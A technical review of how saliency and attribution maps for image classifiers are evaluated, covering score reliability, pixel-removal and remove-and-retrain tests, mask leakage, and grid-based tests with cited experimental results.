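To measure the consistency between images, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. In their analogy, the network is the person under examination, the attribution methods are a set of tests, and each image is an examiner who gives those tests. A statistic called Krippendorff's α measures how well the examiners agree:

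α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if they disagree systematically.

When disagreement is measured as the squared difference in rank, α over thousands of images is almost exactly the average rank correlation between the rankings for two images. For five maps, α would be about 0.5 if the rankings for a typical pair of images were A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, E, D, where the map ranked first for one image is third for the other.

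| Score | Mean colour, all five maps | Random colour, all five maps | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colour, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 100 removals | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 100 removals | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an α below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the experiment was 0.48. Part of that agreement comes from the edge detector, which MoRF consistently ranks near the bottom. With only the four real methods, the highest value was 0.37. Using 20 removals instead of 100 lowered α from 0.48 to 0.29 for MoRF with the mean colour, and from 0.24 to 0.05 for LeRF.

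### Different scores for the same map

The next comparison keeps the attribution method fixed and uses rank correlation to check whether two scores rise and fall together across the test images. MoRF and LeRF use 100 removals, and the fill is the mean colour unless the table gives another.

| Pair of scores | Gradient | Gradient×input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
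| Correlation score and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Correlation score and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with random colour and with mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The correlation score and the MoRF score correlate at only 0.00 to 0.34, although both should be high for a good map. Even two versions of MoRF that remove the same pixels in the same order, but fill them in differently, correlate at only 0.57 to 0.77.

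If the third row uses raw scores, it shows worse agreement than it appears to, because a good map gets a high MoRF score and a low LeRF score, so agreement would show up as a negative correlation. DeepSHAP's 0.77 would then mean that its maps tend to do well in one order on the same images where they do badly in the other. This could happen if the probability falls quickly for some photographs whichever pixels are changed first. Tomsett and colleagues also found that MoRF scores for the four attribution methods tended to rise and fall together from image to image, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67, which fits this explanation. These scores partly measure how easily the network's decision on an image changes, which has little to do with the map.

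### Why the scores disagree

Tomsett and colleagues found two effects that contribute to the reversal between MoRF and LeRF. The first is that filling pixels with the mean colour leaves edges visible. If we paint every pixel along a ship's outline in the mean colour, an outline with a different contrast remains in the same place, and the network can still use the shape. A map that resembles an edge drawing therefore does badly under MoRF. With the same map, LeRF removes the sky and the sea first. These plain blocks of colour carry little information about the class, so the probability hardly changes and the map gets an excellent score. Random colours destroy an outline more thoroughly, and both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did better under MoRF when pixels were filled with them.

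The second effect concerns maps with negative scores. Gradient×input and DeepSHAP give a pixel a negative score if it counts against the class, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first instead of those closest to zero. Removing evidence against "ship" should make "ship" more probable. But the network classified 59% of the test images with confidence above 0.99, so their probabilities could fall a long way but rise by less than 0.01. Under LeRF, these two methods did worse than removing pixels at random. When Tomsett and colleagues kept only the 1,600 images with confidence of 0.8 or less, the same methods did better than random.

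The correlation score and MoRF use different interventions, which is enough to explain why they are so weakly related without either effect. The correlation score uses only single removals, while MoRF accumulates them, and the two-eye detector responds only to accumulated removals. In a photograph with a lot of redundancy, the two scores could therefore differ greatly without either being wrong.

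They also use different information from the map. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that deletion curves depend only on the order of a map's scores. Squaring every score in an all-positive map therefore leaves its MoRF and LeRF results unchanged, even though the picture may look quite different. The Pearson correlation would change because it depends on the values of the scores.

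### Reliability and validity

Tomsett and colleagues say their results illustrate that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. They tested one small network on one dataset. They removed individual pixels, which avoids guessing how large the relevant features are, but removing whole patches might give different numbers. Scores also depended on the class. Maps for frog images did better than average under MoRF and worse than average under LeRF, and nobody has fully explained why.

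The analogy is also imperfect, as Tomsett and colleagues say. Examiners in psychology assess the same person, but each CIFAR-10 image has its own five maps. DeepSHAP might be the better method for a particular image of a frog, and gradient×input for a particular image of a truck. A perfect score would then rank the methods differently on the two images, and α would be low. So a low α doesn't prove that a score is bad, but whatever the cause, it does mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to believe on the next image.

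A high α would prove even less, because a score can give consistent results (reliability) without measuring what it is supposed to measure (validity). If someone scored maps by how closely they resembled an edge drawing, the edge detector would score highest on every photograph and α could be very high, but the scores would contain no information about the network.

Checking validity directly requires correct maps to compare against, and nobody has them for an ordinary trained network. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues generated pictures from simple rules so they would know the right answer. This worked only with very simple models, and the results weren't a good indication of what happened with more complex ones.

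Maps that are certainly wrong are easier to find. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin and colleagues (2023) mixed three dummy maps (a Sobel edge drawing, a Gaussian and random values) with maps from real methods. They tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and two networks on ImageNet. No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies badly, so the edge detector's success in the earlier experiment was not just an accident of one small network.

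### Has agreement improved?

It has improved within some scores, but much less between different scores, networks and datasets.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got much higher values of α from scores that don't remove any pixels. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes, and measured precision, the share of a map's positive scores that fell on the two target photographs. Over 10,000 mosaics and eight methods, the α for precision was 0.71 for a ResNet-50 and 0.56 for VGG-11, a smaller network. The ResNet-50 value rose to 0.88 when the mosaics contained only tabby cats and sports cars, and dropped to 0.25 when they contained two similar-looking breeds of mountain dog.

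One of their other scores reached 0.98 on those same mountain dogs, and it is a good example of reliability without validity. The score is sensitivity, the proportion of the attribution on the target photographs that is positive:

sensitivity = positive attribution / (positive + negative attribution)

with both amounts counted as magnitudes. A method that never gives negative scores has a sensitivity of 1 on every mosaic, wherever its scores fall. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own explanations and one of the four methods in this comparison, gives hardly any negative scores. It can therefore take a high place on mosaic after mosaic without distinguishing the two breeds, which probably accounts for much of the agreement.

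Fresz and colleagues judged by eye that their scores usually ranked the methods differently, and didn't calculate an α between scores. They also acknowledge that a map can get an undeservedly good score by putting all its relevance on a single pixel.

Another way to raise α is to change the network. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) did this by including altered images in the training data and using focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies with confidence. It reports significant improvements across scores, datasets and methods. This fits the causes above, since images with missing pixels become less unusual for the network and its probabilities have more room to rise. Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network, because the retrained network may use different pixels.

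Removal tests still give very different rankings across networks and datasets. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets (ImageNet, food, scenes and satellite images). They tested 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order (MoRF or LeRF), without pairing every network with every dataset. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

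| What differed between the two cases | Comparisons | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| MoRF or LeRF | 9 | 0 |

Duan and colleagues tried a fill value that had restored agreement between MoRF and LeRF in its inventors' experiments, but they found no strong correlation between any two of the four cases they tested. Yet the rankings were stable during training. For a ResNet-18 on satellite images, they barely changed between epoch 100 and epoch 200. Random error therefore can't easily explain the disagreement. Each combination of network, dataset and removal order seems to have a fairly stable ranking of its own, so the method that ranks first on CIFAR-10 may rank lower elsewhere, even if the CIFAR-10 result is perfectly repeatable.

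Duan and colleagues respond by pooling all 26 rankings into a single leaderboard, expecting the biases of pixel removal to matter less as the cases become more varied. That is reasonable for biases that differ from case to case, but pooling would not remove a bias that all the cases share. Gradient×input comes first, followed by Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, comes last. The top three methods all estimate contributions relative to some baseline, which is close to what a removal test measures, and this similarity may partly explain their lead.

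Other comparisons have been similarly discouraging. Fresz and colleagues summarise the benchmark by Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) as inconclusive, with scores that partly contradict each other. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude more broadly that existing evaluations don't provide a fair or meaningful comparison, because each makes implicit assumptions. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2026), in *FRIES*, estimate how inconsistent the scores are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) addresses faithfulness testing on breast MRI scans.

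*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found that the most reliable scores for satellite images were robustness scores, which measure whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly. Faithfulness scores were less reliable because the evidence for a class can be redundant, as when forest fills the whole picture. But an edge drawing is also stable under small changes, so robustness scores can't replace faithfulness scores.

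*DocXEval* (2026), the most recent evidence, compared scores outside image classification, on models that process documents, across several datasets and methods. Scores that differed only in how much of the input they altered agreed strongly. One faithfulness score correlated at around 0.5 to 0.65 with several others, which is stronger than any correlation between the correlation score and MoRF on the CIFAR-10 network. Two other scores showed no correlation with any other faithfulness score.

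## Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

Images with blanked-out pixels are out-of-distribution for most classifiers, and the predictions can be badly wrong. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of an ImageNet photograph of a flatworm, and a standard network, ResNet-50, classified the result as a crossword puzzle. The prediction came from the pattern of black squares, which looks like a crossword, rather than from what was left of the flatworm. Across the dataset, as more patches were blacked out, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of each image removed, the predictions were largely irrelevant to its content.

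This can invalidate a removal test. Jain and colleagues used maps from LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of an image on and off and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. They blacked out the top-ranked regions according to four sets of maps: the ResNet-50's own, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of a network with a quite different design, and maps with random scores. Blacking out regions changed the ResNet-50's predictions at roughly the same rate with all four sets, so the number of regions removed mattered more than which ones they were.

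### A new network for every set of damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". If blank pixels are a problem because the network never met them in training, the obvious answer is to train a network on images with blank pixels. The procedure has four steps:

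1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
3. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (the top 30%, say) with the dataset's mean colour.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A map scores better when the new network's accuracy is lower, because that means the map found pixels the network needs. The new network was trained on images with blank pixels, so unfamiliarity with them no longer explains a fall in accuracy.

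Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They compared 18 rankings, including a random one and one from a Sobel edge detector, and removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, "keep and retrain", which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, but it barely separated the methods. A later variant, DiffROAR, uses the difference between the two tests. Altogether, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods on CIFAR-10, and ruled out ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

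Removing pixels at random shows how much of the usual fall in accuracy occurs because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

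The next table gives the accuracy of the new networks, in per cent, after the removal of the top-ranked 90% of pixels.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
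| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

At this level, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. The same was nearly always true at lower levels, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad was often worse still. On Birdsnap, a new network given photographs without the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad maps of the gradient was still right 65.02% of the time, less than two points below a network given intact photographs.

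SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed far better than all the other methods. Part of the reason is that squaring makes strongly negative scores count as important, but squaring a single map made the basic methods only slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the rest of the advantage, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture.

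*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar split between explanation methods on CIFAR-10. When the removed pixels were those highlighted by DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, new networks kept their full accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell much sooner with Grad-CAM and three other methods.

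### The new network is not the one being explained

The main objection to ROAR is that it solves the problem of strange images by replacing the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced ROAR, raises this objection. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more sharply that a test on a series of newly trained networks indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas an ordinary removal test measures one particular network.

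The difference matters most when images contain redundant information. Suppose every image consists of two pixels, a left eye and a right eye, and either one is enough to distinguish a cat from a dog. If a network uses only the left eye, a perfect map of it ranks the left eye first. But if we delete the left eye from every image, a new network learns to use the right eye and classifies every image correctly, which is the worst possible score for the map. If we instead delete each eye with probability ½, according to a random ranking, both eyes are missing from a quarter of the images. The new network has to guess on those, so its accuracy is 87.5%, and the random ranking scores better than the perfect map.

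Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a random ranking can beat the best possible one for models that ignore some features, such as a decision stump, which uses only one feature. They believe the problem doesn't affect deep networks, which use all their inputs. But a network that relies heavily on one eye and only slightly on the other would still give a milder version of the same result.

They defend ROAR by arguing that if a new network does worse without certain pixels, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does no worse, either the pixels didn't matter or others contain the same information. In the second case, accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of that information is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

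Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data, and the result supports the objection more than it supports the defence. Each data point has 16 features, only four of which contain information about the class. They ranked the features in the order they considered worst, with the 12 uninformative ones first. When they removed features in this order from a linear model without retraining it, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

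The catch is in how they generated the data:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The class is the sign of z, and the vector a is zero except in the four informative features. The random number η shifts all 16 features in proportion to d, and ε is small independent noise. Apart from chance differences between a and d, the shared shift is ten times as large as the signal. A least-squares model has to cancel the shift by weighing the features against one another, so it generally uses all 16, including the 12 "uninformative" ones. Its accuracy falls when those 12 are removed because the shift no longer cancels. A model retrained without them learns to cancel the shift with the remaining four. ROAR correctly shows that the data can be classified without the 12 features, but this doesn't mean that the original model ignored them.

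### How the hole can give away the class

The new network can also learn from where the pixels are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which used ROAR on CIFAR-100, warned of this early on. If the removed pixels form the shape of a horse, the network can identify the class from that shape alone.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used mutual information to work out how much such clues contribute. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If two classes are equally common, uncertainty about the class C is 1 bit before seeing the image. Images that always settle the class therefore have 1 bit of mutual information with it, and images that contain no clue have 0. More information allows higher accuracy but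 doesn't determine the exact value. At half a bit, for example, the best possible classifier of two equally common classes has an accuracy between 75% and 89%.

Let M be the mask, the record of which pixels are missing, and let x′ be the altered image after filling. We can count the information that x′ and M together contain about the class in two ways. If we look at the mask first and then at the image, the total is I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M), where the bar means "given that we already know". If we look at the image first, it is I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′). The two totals are equal, so

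I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

or, in Rong and colleagues' terms,

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The outcome determines how accurate the new network can be. Feature information is what the remaining pixels add about the class for someone who already knows the mask, and it is the only part the test should measure. Mask information is what the mask gives on its own. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. If the missing pixels all have one conspicuous colour, the mask is visible in the image and adds nothing, so the mitigator is 0 and the mask information counts in full, which is called mask leakage.

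Rong and colleagues illustrate it with a task where the class is the side of the picture an object is on. Suppose a perfect map marks exactly the object, nothing else in the picture reveals the object's position, and we delete the marked pixels.

| | Conspicuous fill | Undetectable fill |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
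| Accuracy of the new network | 100% | 50% |

If the fill is conspicuous, the retrained network can use the hole's position, left or right, to classify every image correctly. The perfect map therefore gets the worst possible score when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The same map gets the best possible score if the fill is indistinguishable from the background.

If the test removes the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), leakage improves a map's score, because higher accuracy now counts as better. Rong and colleagues imagine a useless map that makes the test delete pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A new network can tell the classes apart from the positions of the deleted pixels alone, so the map gets a perfect score. Leakage therefore pushes the LeRF and most-relevant-first (MoRF) rankings in opposite directions.

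To measure the effect, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without the colours. The masks came from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its plain form and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on the masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images and 10% for guessing. A CIFAR-10 mask is in effect a black-and-white image of 1,024 pixels, and evidently that is often enough to identify the class.

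When the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, a small network with three convolutional layers could recover the mask from the altered image almost without error, so the mitigator must be close to zero. Rong and colleagues infer that the colours play no important part in such evaluations. This goes a little too far, because although a new network could classify most images from the mask alone, the experiments don't show that it does so when it also has the remaining pixels. Still, that possibility makes the test hard to trust.

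### Filling the holes from their neighbours

The table suggests the cure, which is a fill that hides the mask. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 images are very similar, with a correlation of 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones. Rong and colleagues therefore estimate each missing pixel as a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

pixel = ⅙ × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

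If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When some of the neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel has its own equation, and a computer solves them all together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising filled pixels by how exactly they match the formula. The small detector network made far more mistakes with this fill, but still fewer than it would with an ideal one.

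They then ranked the eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under every combination of fill, removal order and retraining, and computed rank correlations between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

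With the mean colour, the two removal orders give unrelated rankings, much as Tomsett and colleagues' scores disagreed on their CIFAR-10 network. With the neighbour fill, the rankings agree fairly well. The change is clearest for SmoothGrad maps based on Integrated Gradients. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, they ranked last under MoRF and first under LeRF with the mean colour, but first under both with the neighbour fill. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, ranked third and fourth.

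Rong and colleagues drop retraining because it hardly changes the rankings with this fill. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR on the same machine. ROAD also tests the original network instead of a retrained one, which answers the objection from *GANMEX*.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the earlier disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. That fits the first row of the table but not the second. The network in the second row never trained on altered images, so it could not have learned which holes go with which class, yet its two rankings also went from unrelated to fairly similar. The neighbour fill probably helped there by making the altered images more like the ones the network trained on.

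It doesn't make them normal, however. The accuracies behind the rankings, here for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad under MoRF, are still far apart.

| Network and fill | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network, mean colour | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| New network, neighbour fill | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Original network, mean colour | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
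| Original network, neighbour fill | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |

When removed pixels are filled in from their neighbours, the original network is almost as accurate as one trained on such images if a tenth of the pixels are replaced, but 22 points less accurate if half are. Both networks get the same information, so the gap arises because the filled-in images are unfamiliar to the original network. Rankings of methods with and without retraining can agree well even if the accuracies without retraining are all too low, so ROAD is better suited to comparing methods than to measuring how much a network depends on particular pixels.

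The first row also shows leakage. When the removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, the new network was no less accurate with half the pixels removed than with a tenth removed.

The agreement between MoRF and LeRF doesn't carry over well to larger images. On Food-101, the neighbour fill raised it from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, as in ROAD. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves are very close together on this dataset, so small differences can reorder them. They add that perfect agreement may not even be desirable, because a method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Both points are fair, but they leave little reason to prefer ROAD on Food-101 for consistency between MoRF and LeRF. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed on this dataset, at about 0.8 in both orders.

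### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a map could raise its score without adding any information about the network.

Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If we process a signal without going back to its source, the result can't contain more information about the source than the signal did. Let X be the image and A its map. Let Z stand for everything on the model's side, meaning which network it is and which attribution method made the map. If Ã is the map after some processing that uses only A, and possibly some independent random numbers, then

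I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Conditioning on X means that we compare maps of the same image, so we don't also count what a map reveals about the image. Blurring a map requires neither the network nor the image, so a blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original map.

The theorem doesn't forbid the map's ROAR score from improving, and Song and colleagues prove by example that it can. An image has two pixels, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The class is simply X₁. Z is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the image, and says which pixel the network and attribution method present as important:

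- If Z = 1, the map is (2, 1).
- If Z = 2, the map is (1, 2).

Anyone who sees the map knows Z, so the map contains 1 bit of information about Z. The test removes the top-ranked half of the image, which is one pixel, by setting it to 0. If Z = 1, this leaves (0, X₂), which contains no information about the class. If Z = 2, it leaves (X₁, 0), which still contains the class.

The processing step replaces the map (A₁, A₂) with (A₁ + A₂, A₁ + A₂ − ε), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. A₁ and A₂ always add up to 3, so the new map is always (3, 3 − ε) and contains no information about Z. But it always ranks the first pixel higher, so the test always removes X₁ and leaves (0, X₂).

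| Map | Information about Z | Information left about the class | Best accuracy of a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 bit | 0.34 bits | 75% |
| Processed | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |

Lower accuracy counts as better, so the map improved its score by losing everything it contained about the network.

This example proves that a good score doesn't require information about the network, but not that the map with the better score is less faithful. Any network that classifies these images correctly has to use the first pixel, and the processed map always points to that pixel. The processed map is therefore right about every accurate network, even though it no longer depends on the network, while the original map is wrong about such a network half the time. Similarly, blurring destroys information but might also average out noise and so rank the pixels better.

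A simpler experiment avoids this difficulty because it uses no map. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the photographs in CUB-200, which covers 200 kinds of birds, and then trained new networks.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
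| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither ranking contains any information about a network, yet at 50% the rectangle is ahead by 43 points. The likely reason is that a network can largely make up for a single missing pixel using the pixels next to it, but if a rectangle covers the bird's head, no neighbouring pixels show what was there.

Blurring a map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together, which moves the mask from the first row towards the second. Song and colleagues tried a Gaussian blur and a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the largest one in the surrounding 3×3 square. They tested both on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, with nine kinds of map and with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed, for 81 comparisons per filter. The Gaussian blur lowered accuracy in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. The maximum filter lowered it in 74 under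 ROAR and 76 under ROAD. Many of the differences were small, especially outside CUB-200, so these counts are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Only Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern, and its maps are already so coarse that a blur hardly changes them.

They also measured the roughness of the masks by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 4×4 mask with half the pixels missing, a chessboard pattern has a total variation of 24, because all 24 pairs of neighbours differ. If the missing pixels fill one half of the square, it is 4. For the unblurred methods, mask roughness alone explained 82 to 85% of the variance in ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on how many pixels were missing, and 90 to 95% on SVHN and CUB-200.

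Roughness could be related to quality because the evidence for "horse" is concentrated on the horse, and a method that finds it will produce smooth masks. The blurring experiment and the random rectangles suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. They also make Hooker and colleagues' results less surprising. The two methods far ahead of the others removed whole objects, while the random ranking scattered its pixels. A scattered ranking is a weak baseline for a smooth map, and a random mask with the same roughness would be a fairer one. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had reported the effect five years earlier. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM under ROAR on CIFAR-10, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

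The neighbour fill can't be expected to correct this bias and may strengthen it. It restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly, so a scattered mask removes very little information, but in the middle of a large hole it has no original pixels nearby to work from. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the masks along with the ROAR or ROAD scores, rather than abandoning either method.

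### Shifting an image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all, first because deletion leaves each pixel either intact or gone. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. The map (1, 2, 0) matches this difference, while (2, 1, 0) swaps the first two scores. A new network can tell the images apart as long as either of the first two pixels remains, so accuracy falls only once both are gone, and the two maps get the same result.

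The second complaint is that the result depends on describing the image by its pixels. If one class of images is slightly brighter all over, the test has to delete every pixel to hide the difference. If we described the same images by their average brightness and each pixel's deviation from it, deleting the average would be enough.

GOAR therefore subtracts the map from the image, in growing amounts. The subtracted pattern could reveal the class, as a mask can, so GOAR then adds noise and cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. A new network is then trained on the results. In a test on artificial data with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed a map known to be correct with more and more noise. The map's GOAR score got steadily worse, while its ROAR and ROAD scores stayed the same.

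On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, ROAR and ROAD ranked every attribution method below the random baseline, with very small differences between methods. GOAR separated the methods clearly and ranked the gradient and SmoothGrad highest. This may partly be because GOAR subtracts the attribution from the image. That makes sense for a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the image's colours, but a Grad-CAM map shows only which regions matter, and subtracting it would just darken them. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim is only to rank them by importance. GOAR also trains new networks, so it is open to the same objection that these aren't the network being explained.

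### What a good score is evidence of

If accuracy falls steeply under ROAR, the map highlighted pixels with information about the class that a new network couldn't recover from the rest of the image or from the mask. This is a fact about the dataset. It is also evidence about the original network if that network relied on the same information, which is plausible for an accurate classifier of photographs with one object each. But a map that just covered the object would get much the same score for every accurate network, including one that recognises huskies by the snow. A poor score is even harder to interpret, because redundancy, mask leakage or a rough mask can each lead to a poor score for a map that correctly shows what the network uses.

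ROAD tests the original network, but on partly reconstructed images, and a blurred map may get a good score because of its shape.

Jain and colleagues' experiment with four sets of maps suggests a better test. They repeated it on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches, so that they could leave patches out instead of painting them black. Removing the patches highlighted by the transformer's own maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by those highlighted by the maps of a second transformer trained from a different random start. Using the ResNet-50's maps or the random ones changed few predictions. The comparison between the two transformers' maps is the most informative, because both sets come from the same method and network design and should be about equally rough. Blur can't easily explain the difference between them, so it probably reflects something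 particular to the first network.

Most networks in CIFAR-10 experiments are convolutional and can't leave patches out, but they can learn to handle blank ones. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable when patches were removed. F-Fidelity, a more recent test, also adapts the network to missing pixels. If the maps are computed after this training, the test examines the same network that the maps explain. Because the holes are random, the network also can't learn to associate their shapes with classes. Like other retraining, though, this doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

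## Maps checked against planted features

In removal tests, with or without retraining, nobody knows beforehand what the network uses. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a network can use or has to use. They can disconnect part of the image from the output, so any map that highlights that part is wrong. Or they can mark the training images in a way that reveals the label, so a good map of the trained network should highlight the mark. Disconnecting part of the image guarantees that the network can't use it, but adding a mark works only if the network learns to rely on it, which someone has to check.

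### Cells that cannot affect the output

The basic grid test works like Fresz and colleagues' mosaics, but with four photographs of different classes. Its score, L, is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls in the cell showing the class being explained. L is 1 if all of the positive attribution falls in that cell and 0.25 if it is spread evenly over the grid. The test has a weakness because the network sees the whole grid, so one cell can affect the network's output for a class shown in another. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, show this happening in a grid with two breeds of dog. A map that highlights the wrong dog gets a low L, although it may correctly show what the network used.

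They therefore rewired the network for their DiFull test so that each photograph in the grid goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part that turns features into class scores. The score for the top-left photograph then depends on that photograph alone, so any attribution elsewhere is an error. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. A less strict version, DiPart, gave very similar results. It keeps the separate heads but processes the whole grid together, so a neighbouring photograph can affect the score only as far as the network's filters reach across the border.

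The main experiments used VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each test used 2,000 maps per method.

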